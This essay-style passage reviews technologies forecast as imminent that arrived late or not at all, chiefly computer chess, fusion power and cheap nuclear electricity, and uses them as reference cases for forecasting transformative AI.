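# Technologies Forecast as Imminent That Arrived Decades Late or Never

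## What it means for a technology to be forecast as imminent and arrive late

Some technologies that researchers, companies or governments said were ten or twenty years away arrived decades late or have still not arrived. Fusion power is the best-known case. Physicists have been forecasting it for about seventy years, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Cheap nuclear electricity, machine translation, driverless cars and the human-level AI that researchers of the 1960s thought was close have similar histories, though with different outcomes.

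These histories are useful to anyone who has to plan around transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used his term for AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who study the question disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by then, and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

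### Plans that need an early date

Some plans succeed only if a technology comes soon, and past plans of that kind offer a way to test them. In a small example from 1968, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Internet Chess Club (2025) puts the stake at $2,500. Shortly before the deadline in 1978, Levy played the strongest program of the day, CHESS 4.7 from Northwestern University. He lost one game, drew one and won the match. In December 1989 a later program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0. McCarthy was right about where the technology was heading, but he lost the bet because Levy's defeat came eleven years after the deadline.

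Careers and research programmes can have the same structure, with more at stake. Ord lists work that takes years to produce results, including founding a research field, completing a PhD and writing a book. Someone who gives these up for work that produces results within two years is betting on an early date, even if they don't think of it as a bet. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that people who work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

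One reply under Ord's essay disputes the advice. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automatic in under five years, and argues that effort aimed at early arrival has more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival is more dangerous. The commenter also says that work done for an early date usually stays useful if the date slips, while work done for a late date is less useful if the technology arrives early. Old forecasts of other technologies bear on the claim about slipping dates, since they show what early-date plans were worth once the date had slipped, but they can't settle how much leverage anyone has today.

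### What counts as arrival

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing which event it refers to. Four milestones are worth keeping apart:

- Demonstration: the technology works at least once, under conditions its builders control.
- Working product: customers can get it and use it for its intended job.
- Competitive price: it costs no more than whatever it is meant to replace.
- Wide use: a large share of the people who could use it do.

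Chess computers were in a great many homes while the best of them still lost to the best humans. Alex Bernstein, an IBM engineer, wrote the first complete chess program in 1957. Microchess, which a recent college graduate wrote for home computers in 1976, went on to sell several million copies in later versions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Microcomputer Chess*. Fidelity Electronics had an instant success with a chess board called Chess Challenger, even though its program played below amateur level, according to the museum's *Computer Chess Boards*. A forecast that "computers will play chess" could have meant any of these events, which were decades apart.

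Once the milestone is clear, the signed error of a forecast is the actual year minus the forecast year. It is positive when the technology came later than forecast and negative when it came earlier, so a collection of signed errors shows whether forecasters tend to predict too early or too late, as well as how far off they were.

The standard example comes from a speech that Herbert Simon gave on November 14, 1957. He wrote it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). One of its four predictions was that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, or by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, so the signed error is 1997 − 1967, or +30 years.

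Even this clean case involves some choices. "Within ten years" allows any year up to 1967, and the calculation uses 1967, the reading most generous to Simon. Counting the ten years from publication in 1958 would make the error +29. The 1997 match also may not fulfil the prediction. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought it did not, because IBM had built the machine to beat one particular opponent and it would probably have gone out in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Someone who wants a working product might use 2006 instead, when Deep Fritz, a program running on hardware anyone could buy, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

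| Event | Forecast for | Happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats Levy in a match (McCarthy) | 1978 | 1989 | +11 years |
| A program beats the world champion in a match (Simon) | 1967 | 1997 | +30 years |
| The same, on commercially available hardware (a stricter reading of Simon) | 1967 | 2006 | +39 years |

The wording of McCarthy's bet mattered even more. CHESS 4.7 beat Levy in one game in 1978, which Internet Chess Club calls the first computer win over a human master in serious play. If one game is enough, McCarthy's forecast has an error of zero.

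The signed error for a technology that has not arrived is still unknown, but it has a minimum. If a technology was forecast for 1980 and is still missing in 2026, the error is at least +46 years. Its waiting period is also 46 years, measured from the forecast arrival date to the actual arrival, or to today if the technology has not arrived.

Transformative AI is hard to date in this way because it is defined by its effect on the world. Read strictly, that definition puts arrival at wide use or later. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition with several alternatives, one of which is AI that can do, unaided, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, for about what it would cost to employ people. That is a competitive-price milestone, and AI could reach it years before the economy looked any different. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported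 that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

Ord answers this kind of complaint by arguing that planners need a deadline more than a crisp test. He places his threshold at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or where it has doubled the rate of technological progress, because plans should have their effect before then. A commenter objected that these events could come at quite different times and that people will argue for years over whether each has happened. Ord granted that the timing could differ, but said that with a verifiable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, planners would also have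 to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline. Both seem right, but Ord's choice means that nobody will be able to compute a signed error for his 2038 date without an argument about which year the threshold was reached.

### How a missed forecast turns out

A forecast that misses its date can turn out in four ways. One is that the technology arrives late, as the chess program that could beat Levy did.

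A forecast technology may arrive in a different form from the one expected. Simon and Newell expected chess mastery to come out of research on how people solve problems, and they said in their speech that a computer could already exhibit intuition and insight. The predicted chess champion arrived in 1997, but Deep Blue won by brute force rather than humanlike insight. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives its speed as 200 million chess positions a second.

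A technology may also arrive without the promised benefit. Nuclear power stations were built, but their electricity was not as cheap as promoters had forecast. Other technologies, such as commercial fusion power, have not arrived at all. People still waiting for a technology cannot tell whether it will arrive late or never, which is much of why these cases are hard to plan around.

A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens first. If it doesn't happen, the forecast is untested rather than wrong. Simon's chess prediction had a minor condition. He predicted that the computer would be champion "unless the rules bar it from competition," as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. The condition doesn't change how the prediction is scored, because no program was good enough for the rules to matter. At the end of 1968, MIT's Mac Hack VI had about the rating of an average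 American tournament player. Conditions about funding matter more. If researchers promise a machine in twenty years on a certain budget and never get that budget, their date hasn't really been tested. It is probably fair to count conditions that forecasters stated at the time and ignore those they thought of afterwards.

### Reference classes and the outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to serve as a guide to it. An outside view is an estimate based on how those past cases turned out, without relying on the details of the new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the outside view with Amos Tversky, liked to explain it with a story about his own mistake.

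Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that in the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the Education Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

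The teams Fox remembered were the reference class, and "seven to ten years, if it gets done at all" was the outside view. Kahneman says that its accuracy in this one instance was a fluke and proves nothing. He defends the method on more general grounds, arguing that a well-chosen class gives a rough idea of the right range and the details of the case can then move the estimate up or down. Planners have since used the method on much larger projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, using cost records from earlier transport projects.

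The weak point of this method is choosing the similar cases. Curriculum teams resemble one another, and so do tram lines. It is much less clear what transformative AI resembles, and a forecaster who compares it to fusion power will get a different answer from one who compares it to the home computer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, observes that people now use the term "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides counting similar cases, and recommends dropping it. Most of that criticism does not apply to the narrow meaning, as long as forecasters say which cases they included and how they chose them.

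How the cases were chosen matters because of selection effects, the distortions that arise when people remember or choose cases because of how they turned out. On Andrew Gelman's blog, in *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Mark Palko asked readers for goals that had proved far harder than people expected around 1970. He offered the war on cancer, fusion reactors, artificial intelligence and artificial hearts, and readers added many more. Every item on such a list is late because people chose it for being late, so the list can't show how often technologies are late. One reader made a similar point, replying that for each goal that had gone slower another had gone much faster, and gave farm productivity as the main example. Palko doubted this, saying that the big surprise in farming had come before 1970 and that people had expected exponential growth in computing since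 1965. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to gather a set of forecasts without looking at the results.

The same caution applies to fusion, nuclear electricity, machine translation, early AI and driverless cars. They are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they illustrate well what a long wait is like but are poor evidence of how likely one is.

### What to ask of each case

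Five questions cover most of what matters when comparing waits for a forecast technology: who forecast what, what the field delivered in the meantime, who kept funding it, whether the forecast date moved, and how the wait ended. For computer chess, the answers are fairly encouraging.

In a 1957 speech, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. A year after that deadline, McCarthy again forecast ten years, this time for a computer to beat the champion of Scotland. Meanwhile, the field produced toys and hobby programs that people were glad to buy, and some of the early profits from Microchess helped to pay for the marketing of VisiCalc, one of the first spreadsheets. Money for the work came from universities, then from customers, and from 1989 also from IBM, which hired two of the researchers behind Deep Thought. A machine that searched positions at enormous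 speed finally beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after the speech.

In a 1998 email exchange with William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in the same position.

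## Fusion power: seventy years of forecasts

Fusion power is already more overdue than computer chess, which arrived thirty years after Simon's date. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades. How far off he was depends on what he meant by "in a controlled manner".

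### How fusion works and what would count as success

A fusion reaction joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Most designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that mixture fuses at the lowest temperature. The nuclei combine into helium, and a fast neutron carries off about 80% of the energy. In a power plant, the neutrons would heat a surrounding blanket, probably containing lithium, and that heat would drive a steam turbine. The neutrons would also turn some of the lithium into more tritium. *Fusion* (1979), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for the US Congress, gives one of the plainer accounts of the process.

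The hard part of fusion is holding the fuel together. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. Even then, two approaching nuclei are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse, according to Stephen Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002). The plasma therefore has to stay hot and dense through many failed collisions without touching a wall, which would cool it. Magnetic confinement holds it in place with magnetic fields, most often in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine first developed in the Soviet Union. Inertial confinement uses lasers or particle beams to crush a tiny fuel pellet so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

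GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) put the density required for magnetic fusion at about 300 trillion particles per cubic centimetre, held for at least one second. At a given temperature, the requirement depends on density multiplied by confinement time, so a denser plasma can be confined for a shorter time. Researchers reached a sufficient density in 1953 and a sufficient temperature in 1962, but by 1983 they hadn't achieved the required density, temperature and confinement time together.

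Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the power used to heat it. Scientific break-even is Q = 1. Producing net electricity, more than the plant consumes, requires a much higher Q. Suppose a reactor's heaters draw 100 megawatts of electricity and deliver half of it to the plasma. If the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, it needs 250 megawatts of heat just to run the heaters. The 50 megawatts delivered to the plasma come back out as heat, so fusion has to supply the other 200, which means a Q of 4. Q has to be higher still to power the magnets and pumps and leave electricity to sell. An operating reactor will need a Q above 10, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). To be competitive, a plant also has to run reliably and produce electricity at a price that utilities will pay.

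Bhabha's forecast was for 1975. If he meant any sizeable controlled release of fusion energy, it came 16 years late, when the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced more than a megawatt in 1991. If he meant getting out more energy than went into the fuel, that happened in 2022, 47 years late. If he meant electricity for sale, that has not happened yet and will be at least 51 years late.

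### The first forecasts failed on physics

Others shared Bhabha's optimism. Between 1951, when the US government began paying for fusion research, and about 1958, people in the field thought the necessary conditions would be fairly simple to reach, and some predicted a working demonstration reactor within ten years, according to GAO. But the plasma kept escaping, and researchers were pessimistic for most of the 1960s. They eventually abandoned one of the three original American designs, the Z-pinch, because they couldn't keep its plasma stable.

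The mood changed in 1969, when Soviet scientists announced that a tokamak had held its plasma for an unusually long time. The result held up, and American laboratories quickly switched to tokamaks. In 1971 officials told Congress that they could show scientific feasibility by 1980 with adequate funding. By 1974 they had moved their forecast for a demonstration power reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. Rowberg records that the responsible committee responded by authorising more money and ordering the programme to speed up.

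### The 1976 plan and the 1980 Act

The most careful of the old forecasts is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the US Department of Energy. The plan laid out five funding paths, called Logics, and gave a separate estimate of when each would produce a demonstration reactor.

| Funding path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
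|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slow path to 2005 would have cost more in total than the reference case or the accelerated path, because the laboratories' running costs would have continued for more years. Only the maximum effort, which paid for many more machines, would have cost more. But the slow path would have kept down the annual cost, which was what Congress voted on.

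The 1998 date depended on physics results as well as funding. ERDA planned to assess the tokamak in 1979 and rate the results good, fair or poor before choosing the next machine. In the reference case, 1998 was the earliest possible date, and the reactor would slip to about 2004 if the assessors decided to wait for more information. People who later cited the plan for "fusion by 2000" usually left out these conditions.

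The administration chose a slower pace than the reference case and told Congress to expect a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010. The committee in charge called the slippage unacceptable. Four years later, the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" and a smaller engineering device by 1990. The legal definition did not require the plant to be economically competitive, so this was a forecast of a demonstration, not of cheap power. Congress also declared that funds, "rather than technical barriers", were limiting progress, and that faster progress would require doubling the annual budget within seven years.

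The Department of Energy opposed an earlier version of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). After the final version passed, the department's deputy associate director for fusion praised the consensus behind it. President Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, spoke of "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled fusion. But the Act did not provide the money, leaving each year's funding to later legislation.

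### Planned and actual budgets

Congress never appropriated close to the amount in ERDA's reference case, as the table below shows. The appropriation figures are Rowberg's, converted to 1978 dollars with his own inflation adjustment.

| Fiscal year | Planned for a 1998 reactor ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 | 43% |
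| 1986 | 794 | 231 | 29% |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 | 16% |
| 1998 | 654 | 99 | 15% |

From 1978 to 1998, the US fusion programme received about $4.5 billion of the planned $15.5 billion, or 29%. By the 1990s it was getting less than a third of what even the slow path to 2005 required. In effect, the United States had chosen Logic I, the path that ERDA thought might never produce a practical system.

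Funding fell behind the plan almost as soon as Carter had signed the Act. Congress had envisaged $616 million for fiscal 1983 but provided $466 million, 24% less. GAO found that by April 1983 the Department of Energy had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant and intended to build one intermediate test reactor instead. The department never built the test reactor either.

In 1990 an advisory panel recommended a new target of 2025 for a demonstration plant. It assumed that a new tokamak would be built in the early 1990s and that the budget would rise from $318 million in fiscal 1990 to $620 million in fiscal 1996. Congress provided $244 million in fiscal 1996. By Dean's figures, the budget fell 38%, from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $225 million in fiscal 1997. Rowberg's figures differ by a few million but show a similar fall. Nobody built the tokamak, and 2025 passed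 without a demonstration plant.

### How much of the delay money explains

Dean attributes most of the delay to a lack of money and political will. In 2002 he blamed "a weak-willed government" for failing to fund and manage a technology that he said had been ready for engineering development for over twenty years. In a later talk, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he added that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by then if the tokamak proposed in 1990 had gone ahead.

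Dean is well informed but not neutral. He chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, ran the government's magnetic confinement division in the 1970s and then became president of Fusion Power Associates, a foundation that promotes fusion. His budget figures are consistent with Rowberg's, but his descriptions of progress can be generous. He says the three largest tokamaks reached conditions "approximating" break-even, while Rowberg gives their best Q with real fusion fuel as about 0.6.

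Still, the argument does not depend on Dean. ERDA's 1976 plan stated its funding condition in advance and in detail, and Congress did not meet it, so the plan's 1998 date was never tested. Rowberg, who worked for Congress's own research service and had no programme to defend, also thought that with full funding a demonstration plant might have been running on schedule.

In September 1979, a year before the Act, GAO auditors warned that parts of fusion research were still basic science, so it was too early to assume that anyone had identified all the problems. The materials then available would have limited the life of a reactor's inner wall to ten years or less. Utility industry experts worried that the tokamak was too complex to make an economic power plant, even if the physics worked. GAO concluded that fusion's commercial potential was unknown and asked the Secretary of Energy to say so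 in future budget requests. The department agreed that fusion was a long-term option but wanted any such statement to mention its large potential benefits as well.

The auditors also noticed that the expected date for break-even kept moving later. These dates are a better test of the funding argument, because Congress did pay for the machine that was supposed to reach break-even. In 1973 officials expected it in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s, and by 1983 they expected it in 1986, at the $314 million Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. The reactor produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half behind ERDA's schedule. It didn't run on a full deuterium-tritium mixture until 1993, and at its best it returned less than a third of the power used to heat the plasma. No tokamak has reached break-even yet.

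Inertial fusion is an even better test because its money came from the nuclear weapons budget and, as Dean himself says, it fared considerably better than magnetic fusion. In 1975 officials told Congress to expect break-even with lasers during fiscal 1978. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a multibillion-dollar laser in California designed to reach that goal, opened in 2009. Its scientists planned to ignite a pellet by 2012 but failed because the pellets did not implode as evenly as their simulations had predicted. They succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The signed error on the 1975 forecast is +44 years, and NIF was already running for the last decade of that delay.

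Some of the funding cuts that delayed fusion were also a response to its slow progress. Budgets rose in the 1970s with the price of oil and fell when oil became cheap again. But Rowberg thinks the turning point in Congress came when members realised that a commercial plant was still decades away. In 1984 a House committee was already concerned about officials' estimates of 40 to 50 years.

Lack of money probably explains why nobody attempted a demonstration plant by 2000. It's much less clear that an attempt would have worked. Whether money or physics was the obstacle made little practical difference to anyone who had planned around the date. The 2000 target depended on twenty years of rising budgets, so relying on it meant predicting what Congress would spend as well as how plasma would behave.

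### What the field produced during the wait

Fusion research made progress during the long delay. According to Dean, the fusion power produced in laboratories rose about 100-million-fold between 1975 and 1995, to more than 10 million watts. Rowberg, using data from the Princeton laboratory, puts the increase at nearly a trillion-fold over thirty years. Yet over much of the same period, official dates for a power plant moved further away. The tokamaks of the 1990s could sustain their output for only a few seconds, and most of the engineering that a power plant needs, such as durable walls and a way to breed tritium, had barely started.

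After the cuts of the mid-1990s, Congress also changed the purpose of the American programme, telling the Department of Energy to concentrate on the underlying science. The programme's name changed from "magnetic fusion energy" to "fusion energy sciences", and its funding moved from the energy account to the science account. In 1999 the White House budget office's fusion examiner told a meeting of advocates that he would judge the programme by the same standards as high-energy physics. The restructured programme had no target date for a power plant, which was probably realistic given its budget. It could not miss another deadline, but people hoping for electricity could no longer tell whether it was on schedule.

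The main effort to build a reactor became international with ITER, a very large tokamak that grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. By the late 1990s its partners had a design, estimated to cost $11.4 billion, but had not agreed to build it. Rowberg attributes part of the hesitation to advances in tokamak theory that raised new doubts about the design. The United States left the project in 1998 and rejoined in 2003.

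When seven partners signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. The date later moved to 2019 and then to 2025. In 2024 the project announced a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The start of operations had slipped by eighteen years since the agreement was signed, though this slightly overstates the delay because the machine planned for 2034 is more complete than the one planned for 2025. ITER's designers are aiming for a Q of 10, meaning that the plasma would produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into it. Even if everything goes to plan, ITER will produce heat but no electricity.

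### Whether fusion is "always thirty years away"

According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to test this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They collected 45 sources from 1986 to 2022 that estimated the number of years until fusion, and separated estimates for the first plant to put power on the grid from those for the first commercial plant. They then looked at how the estimates changed with the year of publication.

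They first fitted straight lines. The expected wait for first power fell by about 2.5 years per decade, and the wait for a commercial plant by about 4.3. If the joke were exactly true, both slopes would be zero. But neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). If there were no real trend, slopes at least this steep would turn up by chance about a fifth of the time. The lines explain less than 8% of the variation in either group. One sentence of the article swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the regression table give them correctly.

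Takeda and colleagues got a better fit with curves, using a quadratic for first power (p = 0.017, explaining about a third of the variation) and a cubic for commercial plants (p = 0.004, explaining 45%). On these curves, the expected wait for first power peaked at 29.2 years in 2006 and fell to 17.8 years by 2023, while the expected wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years in 2001. They concluded that the joke is technically wrong and that progress is accelerating.

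The rise and fall may well be real, since it fits the changes in budgets and, later, in private investment. The accelerating fall is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any quadratic that rises to a peak falls faster and faster afterwards.

About a dozen of the entries in the data are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away. A writer's remark that fusion had been fifty years away since he was a boy was recorded as a forecast of 50 years, and so was a book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this on the grounds that authors choose which number to repeat, so the choice reflects their own expectations. That may be partly true, but the usual number in the joke fell from fifty in the 1990s and 2000s to thirty more recently, so some of the fitted curve must reflect that change.

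They also entered Dean's history twice, once for the 2025 target, which they treated as a 20-year forecast made in 2005. The panel had set that target in 1990, 35 years ahead.

The sample also starts too late to include the most hopeful period. A few targets with specific dates, from before and after 1986, cover a longer period.

| Year made | Forecast or target | For | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
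| 1955 | Controlled release of fusion energy (Bhabha) | 1975 | 20 |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor, reference case (ERDA) | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | Demonstration plant (U.S. Congress) | 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | Demonstration plant (advisory panel) | 2025 | 35 |
| 2023 | First power to the grid (fitted by Takeda and colleagues) | about 2041 | 18 |

These five forecasts were hand-picked and refer to different milestones, so they prove very little. They suggest, though, that recent optimism has mostly returned the expected wait to what it was in 1955. The joke seems roughly right about the forecasts, but it overlooks progress in the physics.

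### The dates that fusion companies now give

Private companies have made most of the boldest recent forecasts. In a 2022 industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, about three in four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Governments have been somewhat more cautious. Britain, for example, has been aiming to complete its prototype plant, STEP, by 2040.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in August 2026 that the machine was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company originally planned to have it running in 2025. A delay of about two years would be small by the standards of the field. SPARC is designed to pass break-even, which no tokamak has done, but it won't generate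 electricity. The company plans to do that with a later plant, which it has been promising for the early 2030s.

Helion, a Washington State company that investors valued at $15.5 billion this year, gave earlier dates than almost anyone else. It said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and its first commercial plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft from 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company has since reworded both forecasts. Its goal for Polaris is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity, however much the machine consumes. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and confused people, though other developers commonly use the term.

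Helion removed a prediction that its Orion plant would start producing electricity by 2028. It now promises that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. One of its executives told a conference this summer that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts until at least 2029 or 2030.

Some physicists doubt that the design will work. One published an analysis this year arguing that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Another doubted Helion's assumption that the fuel nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The company replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool.

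According to the same executive, Helion's contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether beginning operations includes supplying any electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment.

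## Cheap nuclear electricity: the reactors came and the low price did not

Nuclear fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium, reached the grid far sooner than fusion. A 50-megawatt reactor at Calder Hall in Britain was generating electricity in 1956. In the United States, reactors supplied over half of the growth in electricity output between 1972 and 1979, according to GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*. Mid-1950s forecasts that nuclear power stations would be running within twenty years were correct, but they have a bad reputation, largely because of what one official said about the price of nuclear electricity.

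### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that their children could expect to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. In the same passage he looked forward to an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. He had warned the audience that he was speaking for himself because a serious government body should not make predictions.

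Strauss didn't name the source of this electricity, but he probably meant fission. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that he had meant fusion, which the AEC was studying in a secret programme at the time. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the government historian Thomas Wellock finds little to support that claim. Nothing in Strauss's papers suggests that he meant fusion, and his staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the AEC's current work on fission. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He answered that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. In August 1955, the month Bhabha predicted fusion within two decades, Strauss called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

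Few people who worked on reactors were as hopeful. In *The Nuclear Power Deception* (1996), written for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), Arjun Makhijani and Scott Saleska reviewed government and industry studies from the 1940s and 1950s and found none that expected cheap nuclear power in the near future. In a 1948 report, the AEC warned Congress against "unwarranted optimism". In 1950 C. G. Suits, a vice-president of General Electric, said that nuclear power would be expensive and that the public had been misled. Four industrial groups concluded in 1953 that no reactor they could build soon would pay for itself from electricity alone. The more hopeful studies suggested that nuclear power might one day compete with coal. IEER wants nuclear power phased out, but the people it quotes were trying to develop it.

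Electricity companies disliked Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Most of the money went on generating equipment and power lines, so even free fuel would have left about 85% of the cost of electricity for homes and small businesses, according to IEER's *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities*. The phrase was never a realistic forecast, and engineers at the time could see why. A fairer test is whether nuclear power became cheaper than coal.

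In the 1960s cheap nuclear electricity seemed about to arrive. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss to establish the market, and between 1963 and 1967 utilities ordered about 45% of all the nuclear capacity that the United States eventually built. In the mid-1970s regulators still expected new coal and nuclear plants to produce power at similar costs in many places, but nuclear then fell behind. According to an article in Multinational Monitor (1986), nuclear plants of the 1980s cost 2.0 to 2.5 times as much to build as coal plants. Because their fuel is cheaper, nuclear plants could break even at 1.2 to 1.4 times the construction cost of coal plants, but no higher.

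### The forecast of 1,200 gigawatts

The AEC also published forecasts of the country's nuclear capacity and kept raising them during the 1960s. The top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next, according to the magazine Resources. In May 1967 the AEC expected 120 to 170 gigawatts by 1980, with 150 most likely. One gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor. According to figures in Bodansky (2004), American reactors produced an average of 30 gigawatts in 1980, a fifth of what 150 gigawatts of capacity would produce at full power.

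The forecast quoted most often today is that the United States would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had 98. Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* attributes the forecast to the Energy Information Administration but gives no date. That attribution is doubtful, because the agency was founded in 1977, and official forecasts had dropped well below 1,200 gigawatts by then. A more likely source is the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), which came out when expectations were near their peak.

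| Forecast made | By | For | Nuclear capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | AEC | 1980 | 150 (most likely) |
| Probably 1972 | AEC | 2000 | 1,200 |
| 1974 | AEC | 2000 | 850 (low end) |
| 1975 | ERDA | 2000 | 625 (low end) |
| Outcome | | 2000 | 98 |

The United States had 476 gigawatts of total generating capacity at the end of 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1,200-gigawatt forecast implied that nuclear capacity alone would reach two and a half times that total in about 25 years. Even the pessimistic forecast of 1975 was more than six times the actual figure.

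Part of the mistake was overestimating total energy demand. In *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977), J. A. Lane, an Oak Ridge analyst, collected 14 forecasts from 1972 to 1974 that assumed energy use would keep growing as it had before. They averaged 192 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) for 2000, about twice the actual consumption. Most forecasters had extended past trends, often along an exponential curve, but then the price of oil rose and growth slowed.

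A companion report, *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), lists forecasts of nuclear power in 2000 that range from 3 quads, in a Ford Foundation scenario built around conservation, to 94 quads, in a scenario from Westinghouse, which sold reactors. Lane judged the spread too wide for a consensus and chose a figure near the low end of the government's range. Even that figure had nuclear plants making up half of all capacity by 2000. Bodansky's output figures imply that nuclear plants actually supplied about 8 quads that year.

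As demand grew more slowly, utilities needed fewer plants of any kind, and they cancelled 121 reactors after 1974, by Makhijani and Saleska's count. But the reactors they finished cost far more than planned, and slower demand can't explain most of the overrun.

### Why construction cost matters most

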